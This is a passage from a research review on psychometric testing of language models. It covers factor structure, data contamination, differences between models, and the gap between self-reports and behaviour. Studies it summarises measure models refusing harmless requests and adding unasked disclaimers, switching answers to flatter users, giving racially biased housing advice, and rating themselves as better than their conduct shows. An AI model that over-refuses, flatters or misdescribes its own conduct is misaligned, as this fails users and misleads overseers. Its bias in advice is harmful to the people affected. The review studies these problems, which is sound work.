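| Llama 2 | .94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | .72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | .92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | .87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The human data also fall short of 0.95, and with a single factor GPT-4 fits nearly as well. (The last human figure comes from a different inventory.) The difference emerges when the analysis allows for facets, which brings the human data close to an acceptable fit. Adding a term for general agreement makes the human fit acceptable or very nearly so. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fit worse with facets, and with the agreement term the software found no solution for any of the language models.

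Llama 2 has the highest alpha in the table but the worst fit to a single factor. Its answers to a trait's items rise and fall together, but a single trait explains the pattern poorly. Sühr and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should check the factor structure before reading alpha as evidence of reliability.

Their own test has limits. A hundred respondents is a small sample for 60 items, which makes the loadings less precise and lowers measures of fit. They also scored missing answers as 3, the middle of the scale, and the models they tested date from 2023. They suggest that the PaLM models may be better at simulating people, or that a 300-item inventory may work better than a 60-item one.

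An exploratory analysis by Serapio-García and colleagues supports a middle position. In Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, more than 72 percent of the items loaded at least 0.30 on the trait they were meant to measure. In Llama 2-Chat 7B and the tuned Mixtral model, fewer than 45 percent did. The threshold is lenient, since a loading of 0.30 means the trait accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in an item. Even in the two best models, scores for different traits correlated at about 0.4 in absolute value, whereas in humans the traits are only weakly related. Large models seem to portray people whose answers roughly follow the five traits, with too much overlap between the traits.

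Familiarity with the tests could explain some of the order in the answers. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models knew the items and scoring of common inventories, and whether they could aim for a particular score. Most models showed signs of having memorized inventories, including the 44-item Big Five Inventory. A model that knows which statements belong together can answer them consistently without having the trait. That consistency would come from pretraining, but from reading about tests rather than learning how people behave. Such familiarity evidently wasn't enough to make GPT-4's answers to the BFI-2 group into the test's five blocks.

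Sühr and his colleagues also tried testing the GPT models without any persona or prepared first answer. Even at a temperature of 1, the models gave the same answer to most items every time, which left too little variation to analyze. Researchers have to compare many models to learn whether the Big Five describe differences between chatbots.

### 244 models with similar scores

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn and colleagues made that comparison with 244 models from 49 families. They first examined five inventories for content validity, meaning how well the items suit the trait and the respondents. Items written for people were not adequate, but items adapted for language models could be. They then gave the models the inventory that did best.

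Differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits had correlations of at least .92, so a model that scored high on one tended to score high on the other three. Zierahn and colleagues had chosen the most suitable inventory, so badly worded items are a less likely explanation for these results than for those of earlier studies. Their other 2026 paper, *LLMs Aren't Human*, lists six conditions for calling something a personality trait, one of which is that individuals differ on it. They now have much stronger evidence that models don't meet this condition.

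The 3 percent figure could mean that the models are alike, that their answers are noisy, or both. If developers all train for a similar pleasant assistant, their models should have similar scores, as the fine-tuning and ideal-assistant views predict. If each model's answers vary widely, that variation would hide any real differences between models, which would support the measurement view. Tuned models shifted toward desirable traits relative to their base versions, as Han and colleagues had also found in six pairs, so similar training is plausibly part of the explanation.

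The four traits could also have merged for any of several reasons. Mixing base and tuned models in one panel can merge traits that are separate within each group. Suppose that half the models are base models averaging 3.2 on both agreeableness and conscientiousness, and the other half are tuned models averaging 3.7 on both. Even if the two traits vary independently within each half, with a standard deviation of 0.1, they correlate at .86 across the whole panel because fine-tuning raised both. A similar correlation could arise if larger models had more of every favorable trait, as Tosato and colleagues found. Differences in how readily models agree with items could also link the traits, if most items on their scales were keyed in the same direction.

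Each of these causes would leave models differing in only one way, either in how favorably they describe themselves or in how readily they agree. The five human traits would then be a poor way to compare chatbots, even if every chatbot really were calm and kind. An analysis of tuned models alone that estimates traits separately from response bias would show whether the models still differ on any of the five traits.

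### Nine recognizable models

The study by Shao and colleagues seems to contradict this picture. Nine models answered seven questionnaires, 157 items in all, five times each in Chinese and English. The models differed reliably on 19 of the 20 traits and attitudes the researchers analyzed. A classifier trained on four rounds of answers could usually identify the model that produced the fifth. After training on answers in one language, it could also identify models from their answers in the other, with accuracy far above chance: up to 78 percent from English to Chinese and up to 73 percent from Chinese to English.

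Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same profile, which is consistent with Anthropic having trained both toward the same character. Gemini 2.5 Flash and its smaller version, Flash-Lite, had very different profiles, so models from the same developer don't always have similar ones.

Repeatability within one language is weak evidence of personality, because every round used the same prompts, items and options. Sandhan and colleagues found that models change few answers when the prompt stays the same but many when the options change position. Recognition across languages is stronger evidence, since all the words are different, but it could also come from a stable response bias that survives translation, such as a habit of choosing high numbers.

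Such a habit could tell models apart even if their traits were identical. In a hypothetical case, nine models have the same traits but leans spaced 0.1 points apart, from −0.4 to +0.4. Each takes a balanced 157-item test on a five-point scale, and its individual answers vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.6. Each model's average answer before reverse scoring then has a standard error of about 0.05. Matching each average to the nearest known lean would identify the right model about 74 percent of the time.

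Real models are unlikely to differ only in how readily they agree with statements. Switching languages raised some of a model's scores and lowered others, which a uniform tendency to agree wouldn't do. The Claude models scored low on social dominance and high on concern about others, while Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored highest on dominance and opposition to equality. Its answers to individual statements could settle whether that is a real difference in attitude. If Kimi-K2 agrees with statements favoring hierarchy and disagrees with statements favoring equality, it is responding to their content. If it agrees with both, the high score probably reflects a general tendency to agree.

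The same check would work for all nine models. Researchers could use the formulas to separate the trait estimates from the bias estimates, then train a classifier on each. If only the bias estimates identified the models across languages, the recognizable profiles would support the measurement view. If the trait estimates identified them, that would mean the models do have individual tendencies, which would then have to be explained by training.

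### What the missing answers add

In Shao and colleagues' study, 13.32 percent of the items had no valid answer after up to five attempts. The rate ranged from 1.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. It was higher in English than in Chinese for every model. For Kimi-K2, for example, it was 34.1 percent in English and 6.5 percent in Chinese.

Missing answers were concentrated in certain subjects. On the 50-item IPIP inventory, models left about a quarter of the extraversion items unanswered, and an even larger share of the items about emotional stability. About a quarter of answers to questions about group loyalty were also missing. For dominance, sadistic impulses and excuses for immoral conduct, less than 3.4 percent were missing. The models judged statements about right and wrong much more often than they said whether they get upset or enjoy parties.

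This pattern fits the ideal-assistant view quite well. An assistant that claims no feelings would decline to rate "Get upset easily" but still disagree with a statement that favors cruelty. Fine-tuning may have taught models to answer this way, because developers can reward replies in which the model denies having a human life. A habit of choosing high or low numbers whatever the item says can't explain why a model gives no number, or why the missing answers depend on the subject.

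Classifiers given only the list of items a model had left unanswered identified the model 67 to 78 percent of the time. The pattern of missing answers may reflect a model's policy on talking about itself more than its personality. It may also reflect the format of the replies, since Shao and colleagues grouped refusals, statements that an item didn't apply and unreadable replies together as missing answers. They limited replies to 32 tokens, so a model that began with an explanation could be cut off before choosing an option.

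The final rates also understate how often models decline to answer, because an item counted as answered if any of five attempts produced a valid answer. A model that declined an item half the time, independently on each attempt, would end up without an answer only about 3 percent of the time. Claude may therefore have declined many items on the first attempt, even though its final rate was around 3 percent.

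Unanswered items make it harder to compare models as well, since DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in effect took different tests.

### Small differences that a long test can detect

Models can be recognizable from their answers even when differences between models account for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. If the rest of the variance is independent scatter, averaging ten scores raises that share to 24 percent, and averaging a hundred raises it to 76 percent, by the same formula as Cronbach's alpha. A classifier also has an advantage over a trait score because it can use peculiarities in any of the 157 items. A model that always gives an unusual answer to one question about parties is easy to recognize, although that answer barely changes its extraversion score.

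The two studies also differ in the models they tested and the questions they asked. Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 models with one Big Five inventory, while Shao and colleagues chose nine commercial models and asked about morality, social hierarchy and cruelty as well as personality. Two of the largest differences between the nine models were in dominance and opposition to equality, which the Big Five don't measure directly. But differences in openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness were also among the largest, so the extra questionnaires can't explain the whole conflict between the studies.

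Researchers could resolve more of this question by giving Shao and colleagues' nine models the adapted inventory that Zierahn and colleagues used, in several formats and both languages, and then calculating how much of the variance comes from the models, the formats and the scatter of single answers. If the models' share stayed near 3 percent, the nine would be recognizable mainly by small quirks or by answers outside the Big Five. A much larger share would suggest that the 3 percent figure came from the particular 244 models or from how they were tested.

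## Whether the scores predict what models do

A personality score is mainly useful for predicting conduct. If models that call themselves agreeable treated people agreeably, their scores would be useful even if their answers didn't fit neatly into five traits. Most researchers who have checked found that models' self-descriptions hardly match their conduct.

But the studies tested this in different ways. Some looked for a correlation between scores and behavior across models, which would miss the link if all the models were equally kind and described their kindness accurately. Others tested whether one model's scores and behavior vary together from run to run, whether its highest-scoring traits are also the strongest in its behavior, or whether an instruction changes both its self-rating and its behavior.

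### Twelve models, five measures of behavior

Han and colleagues gave the Big Five Inventory and the self-regulation questionnaire to 12 instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They then measured behavior in five ways:

- **Risk-taking:** how many of 32 face-down cards the model would turn over, when good cards earn points and a bad card costs points and ends the game.
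- **Social bias:** which of two groups, such as Black and White, the model assigns to words like "peace" and "violence".
- **Overconfidence:** how far the model's confidence in its factual answers exceeds its accuracy.
- **Inconsistency:** how much that confidence changes when the model rates the same answer again.
- **Sycophancy:** how often the model changes its mind to agree with a user.

The sycophancy task is the one most closely related to agreeableness. The model reads a moral dilemma and answers yes or no. It then answers the same dilemma again, this time with a user's opinion that always contradicts its first answer. Its score is the percentage of dilemmas on which it switches to the user's side. Based on research on people, Han and colleagues expected models that rate themselves as agreeable to switch more often.

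The sycophancy score also includes ordinary inconsistency. If a model says yes to a dilemma 80 percent of the time, regardless of the user's opinion, two independent answers will differ 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and every difference is counted as sycophancy. Asking the question twice without giving the user's opinion would show how much to subtract, but the published procedure doesn't include this step.

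For each model and task, the researchers estimated how self-ratings related to behavior, then compared the direction of each link with the direction expected from human studies. About 24 percent of the links were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the expected direction, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. If self-ratings and behavior were unrelated, only about 5 percent of the links should have been significant, so some may be real, but they don't resemble the links found in humans.

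The results for agreeableness and sycophancy were contradictory. Higher self-rated agreeableness was associated with less switching among the six small models but more among the six large ones. Both results were significant.

The largest Qwen model, with 235 billion parameters, was an exception. Human research gives a clear expectation of how trait and behavior should be related for 28 pairs of trait and task, and Qwen matched it in 23 of them, or 82 percent. GPT-4o matched 68 percent and Claude 64 percent, neither distinguishable from chance. If each match were a coin flip, a result at least as high as Qwen's would occur about once in 2,200 attempts, which is hard to dismiss even with 12 models in the study. But the 28 pairs overlap, since they all come from the same six self-ratings and five measures of behavior, so chance is a likelier explanation than that figure suggests. Size alone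 can't explain the result, because the larger Llama model didn't stand out.

The design also makes the other models' poor results less surprising. Each model had its own analysis, so differences in agreeableness between models played no part. The analysis compared a model's own 27 sets of answers and accounted separately for temperature and background instruction, so most of the remaining variation was chance differences between runs. If Claude rates its agreeableness 4.3 in one run and 4.4 in the next, there is little reason to expect that difference to predict how often it gives way to a user. A model with a real and very steady trait could therefore fail this test. The analyses that group several models can detect differences between them, but each size group had only six models.

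### Telling a model to be agreeable

A second experiment by Han and colleagues avoids this problem by trying to change the trait. They told the models to adopt an agreeable persona, described with trait keywords in three styles of prompt, then measured self-ratings and sycophancy again. They used logistic regression, as in their comparison of base and tuned models, to estimate from a score whether the prompt had included the persona.

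Self-rated agreeableness had a coefficient of 3.95, so each standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 52. Sycophancy had a coefficient of 0.03, which changes the odds by about 3 percent and could easily be due to chance. A persona with strong self-control likewise raised self-rated self-regulation and conscientiousness but had no reliable effect on how many cards the models would turn over.

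The figure of 0.03 somewhat overstates the contrast. Across the three prompt styles, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and its statistical significance from clearly insignificant to highly significant. A coefficient of 0.32 means the odds rise by about 38 percent, so at least one way of describing the persona probably affected behavior a little.

It is also debatable whether an agreeable character should fail this test of sycophancy, since a kind person may be warm to someone who disagrees and still keep their view of a moral dilemma. The self-rating was a much easier test, because a model told that it is kind and cooperative only has to repeat this on the questionnaire. When Serapio-García and colleagues had models write social media posts as people with assigned traits, the traits showed up in the posts. Persona instructions can therefore affect more than self-ratings,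 at least when the task is to write in the persona's voice.

### Questionnaires against replies to real requests

Card games and forced yes-or-no answers differ from what chatbots normally do. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used 104 real requests from chatbot conversations, Reddit and an advice column, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely these replies matched their own thinking. A reply counted as agreeable if people's ratings of it had a correlation of at least .30 with their agreeableness scores.

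The researchers then calculated how likely each of eight open models was to write each reply. A model's score for a trait was the average log probability of the replies linked to that trait, with every request weighted equally. For each model, they ranked the five traits by score and compared that ranking with the ones from the 44-item Big Five Inventory and its 10-item short form. In the table, 1 means identical rankings, −1 means opposite ones, and unrelated rankings average zero.

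| Model | Long and short questionnaire | Long questionnaire and replies | Short questionnaire and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | .30 | .30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .70 | −.50 | −.80 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | .67 | .60 | .36 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .90 | .20 | .10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .92 | .41 | .67 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .90 | .70 | .90 |
| Qwen 3 30B | .89 | −.50 | −.67 |
| Qwen 3 235B | .21 | .90 | .05 |
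| Average | .77 | .26 | .11 |

The two questionnaires mostly agree with each other but not with the replies. Results were similar for ten basic values, such as benevolence and power. Two values questionnaires agreed with each other at .74 on average, but with the replies at only .31 and .28. High agreement between the questionnaires is to be expected, though, because the shorter test in each pair is a cut-down version of the longer one.

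Qwen 3 235B stands out again, with a correlation of .90 between its replies and the long questionnaire, but the correlation with the short questionnaire is only .05. Because five traits can be ranked in only 120 ways, a random ranking would reach .90 about 4 percent of the time. With eight models, there is a fair chance that one would do so by luck.

Reply probabilities are also a flawed measure of conduct. A long reply is less likely than a short one because it has more tokens, so a trait with long replies would rank low in every model. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with probabilities averaged per token and still found the gap. But the probability of a reply also depends on its subject and phrasing, which can easily outweigh the effect of any trait. A better test would compare an agreeable and a disagreeable reply to the same request, matched for length and style.

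The questionnaires and replies at least seem to measure related things in people. When the researchers set aside a fifth of the raters at a time, those raters' questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with.

Song and colleagues also tried to explain the gap. They asked seven of the models whether a given item measured a given trait or value, and scored the answers with F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The models averaged .83 for items from the 44-item inventory but only .09 for the requests and replies. The researchers then rewrote the inventory to hide what it measured. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. After the rewrite, the five traits explained an average of 24 percent of the variation in a model's answers, down from 49 percent,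 and the share fell in all eight models.

The answers were less consistent when the items were rewritten to be indirect, so much of the original consistency seems to come from recognizing the trait. Average agreement between the questionnaires and the replies also rose with the rewritten items. But indirect items may be worse at measuring the trait, and no people took the rewritten version, so some of the drop in consistency could come from the rewriting itself.

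### Reference letters, housing and moral advice

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared scores and conduct across models. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then gave 16 of them a practical task for each subject:

- For sexism, each model wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with the same ages and occupations. The researchers counted words that fit stereotypes, such as "warm" for women and "confident" for men.
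- For racism, it recommended neighborhoods in ten American cities to users who differed only in whether they said they were Black or white. The score was the gap in the neighborhoods' average social and economic conditions.
- For morality, it gave advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague. GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld a value such as loyalty or respect for authority.

If the questionnaires predicted behavior, models that scored higher for sexism would have written more stereotyped letters. Every correlation between a questionnaire and its task was negative or weakly positive. For racism and sexism, the models that behaved worst tended to score as the least prejudiced.

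In the housing results, the gap between recommendations to white and Black users grew with model size within the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.86 for the smallest model to 1.83, 2.66 and 3.21. Jung and colleagues note that larger models tended to score lower for racism on the questionnaire. A larger model may be better both at spotting a racist statement and at remembering which neighborhoods are rich and which are mostly Black. If so, the growing gap partly reflects knowledge of American cities rather than growing prejudice. Users would get the same biased advice either way, and the questionnaire scores did not predict it.

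The letters are weaker evidence because of a flaw in the word list. The stereotypically female words include "her" and "him" but not "his". If the researchers used the list as printed, "her work" adds a stereotyped word to a woman's letter, while "his work" adds nothing to a man's. This would raise any model's sexism score, however fair its letters, especially if the model uses many possessives.

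Jung and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mismatch. A blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter doesn't. The rating scale may also distort the answers. The first reason implies that less obvious questions might predict a model's behavior better than this questionnaire does.

### Reading traits from activations

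If self-descriptions mislead, researchers could try to measure a trait inside the model. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* proposes a way to do this with persona vectors. For extraversion, it works as follows:

1. The model answers a set of questions three times: with a prompt to be extraverted, with a prompt to be introverted, and with a neutral prompt.
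2. Another language model scores the extraverted and introverted answers from 0 to 100. The average scores are the two anchors.
3. The researchers calculate how far the neutral activations lie along the persona vector from the introverted to the extraverted ones.
4. They place the trait score at the same point between the two anchors.

The formula is

score = low anchor + w × (high anchor − low anchor),

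where w is the position found in step 3, from 0 to 1. If the anchors are 10 and 90 and the neutral activations lie a quarter of the way along, the score is 10 + 0.25 × 80, or 30.

The method gave very stable scores. When the researchers reworded the prompts in ten ways, the standard deviation of Qwen-2.5-7B's neuroticism score was 0.8 points, compared with 18.1 on the 50-item inventory and 9.0 on the 120-item one. But stable scores don't necessarily predict behavior, and the researchers never checked whether the activation scores did. They also tested only three small open models.

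The judge model also scored the models' free answers to open-ended questions, which allows a rough comparison with the activation method. For Llama-3-8B, the activation method gave a neuroticism score of 32, while the free answers scored 12. The scores were 51 and 39 for extraversion, and 96 and 95 for agreeableness. The free answers aren't everyday conduct, and the same judge supplied the anchors, so even the close match on agreeableness is not strong evidence that the scores predict behavior. A better check would test whether activation scores from many models predict something absent from the prompts, such as patience in a long argument about code.

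### How much a score should be expected to predict

Defenders of personality scores can point out that human scores don't predict single acts well either. Correlations of around .2 or .3 are typical, because what someone does on one occasion also depends on the situation. In a comparison of only 16 models, like the one by Jung and colleagues, a true correlation of .2 would produce a negative sample correlation nearly a quarter of the time.

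A trait score should predict the average of many acts better than it predicts a single act. If the score correlates at .2 with each act, and the acts correlate at .1 with one another, the score should correlate at about .53 with the average of 20 acts. A null result is therefore more informative when it comes from many samples of behavior.

A second reply is that the links between traits and task behavior in people may not carry over to models. In people, extraversion goes with risk-taking partly because extraverts seek excitement and respond strongly to rewards. A language model may sound sociable without doing either. The card task also has a correct answer for a player who wants the highest average score. If three of the 32 cards are bad, a good card adds 10 points and a bad one subtracts 45, that player should turn over 16 cards. A model that chooses 16 may just be good at arithmetic.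 Only half of the significant links ran in the human direction, which shows that the models don't resemble people in this respect, but they could still have dispositions of another kind.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) partly answers this reply, because its scenarios don't depend on human research into traits and tasks. The researchers turned questionnaire statements into situations in which the same preference should matter, and people checked these situations. Across 25 models and four traits, self-ratings often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait in the scenarios. However, the researchers warn that a mismatch doesn't always mean the self-description is false. When nearly everyone agrees on the right thing to do in a situation, a model may do it whatever its usual preference.

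The tasks may also be too unreliable to correlate with anything. Noise in either measure weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the task).

With a true correlation of .5, a test reliability of .9 and a task reliability of .2, the observed correlation would be only about .21. Low reliability is a serious problem for risk tasks, some of which gave Meyer and colleagues very inconsistent results. It doesn't explain Jung and colleagues' findings as easily, because the variation they report between repeated runs implies a reliability of about .8 for the sexism task and .99 for the racism task. Different wordings of the requests might have given less consistent results, however.

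Contreras (2026) addressed all three replies in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. The answers formed five reliable factors. He then collected 2,500 samples of open-ended behavior and had 151 people and several language models rate them.

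Self-reports correlated with the human ratings at .09 on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Even the top of that range is below the typical human figure for a single act, although Contreras had about 100 samples of behavior per model. After he corrected for noise in the ratings, the correlations for four of the five factors were still near zero. Verbosity correlated at .40, which was 71 percent of the highest correlation possible given the noise. Models may describe their verbosity more accurately because it is easy to observe, or because it isn't flattering or shameful enough to distort the answer.

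Contreras also found that, for a factor he calls responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with ratings by language models but only .18 with ratings by people. A researcher who used only language models as judges could therefore conclude that self-reports worked fairly well.

### What the four explanations predict

On the fine-tuning view, self-description and conduct should change together, unless fine-tuning mainly teaches a model how to talk about itself.

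Song and colleagues tested this with four base models and their fine-tuned versions. After fine-tuning, questionnaire scores for socially approved qualities rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the corresponding reply scores rose in seven and fell in five. The changes in the replies across the ten values were similar across the four pairs (average cosine similarity .78), but they bore almost no resemblance to the changes in the questionnaire answers (−.10). This is evidence against the idea that both sets of changes came from one new disposition, at least for values, though fine-tuning could well have caused both.

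According to the strong form of the pretraining view, a model's self-ratings should predict its behavior in the same directions as in people, because a model that has learned how agreeable people talk and act should connect the two. Models do seem to have learned how people's answers go together. In the study by Jung and colleagues, models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of .47), as people do, although 17 models are too few to be sure. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, a young person or a right-wing one, the models' questionnaire answers shifted much as real survey answers differ between such groups. The probabilities of the models' replies also changed, but those changes did not resemble the human differences. So models can reproduce human patterns on a questionnaire without following them elsewhere, and they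 could have learned the questionnaire patterns from reading about surveys.

The ideal-assistant view predicts that models will look better on questionnaires than in practice, especially where the question makes the admirable answer obvious. Consistent with this, some models gave biased housing advice even though they scored as unbiased on questionnaires, and models answered less consistently when Song and colleagues disguised the items. Compared with the questionnaires, the replies also ranked power higher in all eight models and never ranked conscientiousness higher. But the replies ranked hedonism lower in all eight, which doesn't suggest that the questionnaire answers had been hiding it, and most other traits and values moved up in some models and down in others, so flattering self-description can't be the whole explanation.

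The gap is awkward for the persona selection model, which makes the stronger claim that the Assistant character's traits largely determine a chatbot's behavior. Its supporters would have to say that the character is often wrong about itself, or that how a chatbot plays card games or gives housing advice reveals little about the character's traits.

The measurement view predicts that scores will have little to do with behavior, which is roughly what researchers have found. But random scatter can't fully explain this, because Contreras's self-report factors were highly reliable and still predicted almost nothing. Something stable must produce the answers, such as a response bias or a fixed and inaccurate self-image. A response bias alone wouldn't make self-rated agreeableness change so much when a model is instructed to be agreeable, so the answers must depend partly on the content of the items.

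The data therefore count most against the strong forms of the fine-tuning and pretraining views, which assume that a single disposition produces both a model's answers and its actions. They don't yet show how much of the gap between answers and actions comes from an idealized self-image and how much from response bias. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model to give way to users in moral dilemmas and another to hold its ground, with no text about character in either training set. They would then ask both copies how easily other people sway them, using equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. If each copy described itself accurately, that would suggest self-description depends on conduct. If both said they were hard to sway and rejected the opposite statements, an idealized self-image would be the better explanation, and if both agreed with the statements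 and their opposites, response bias would be.
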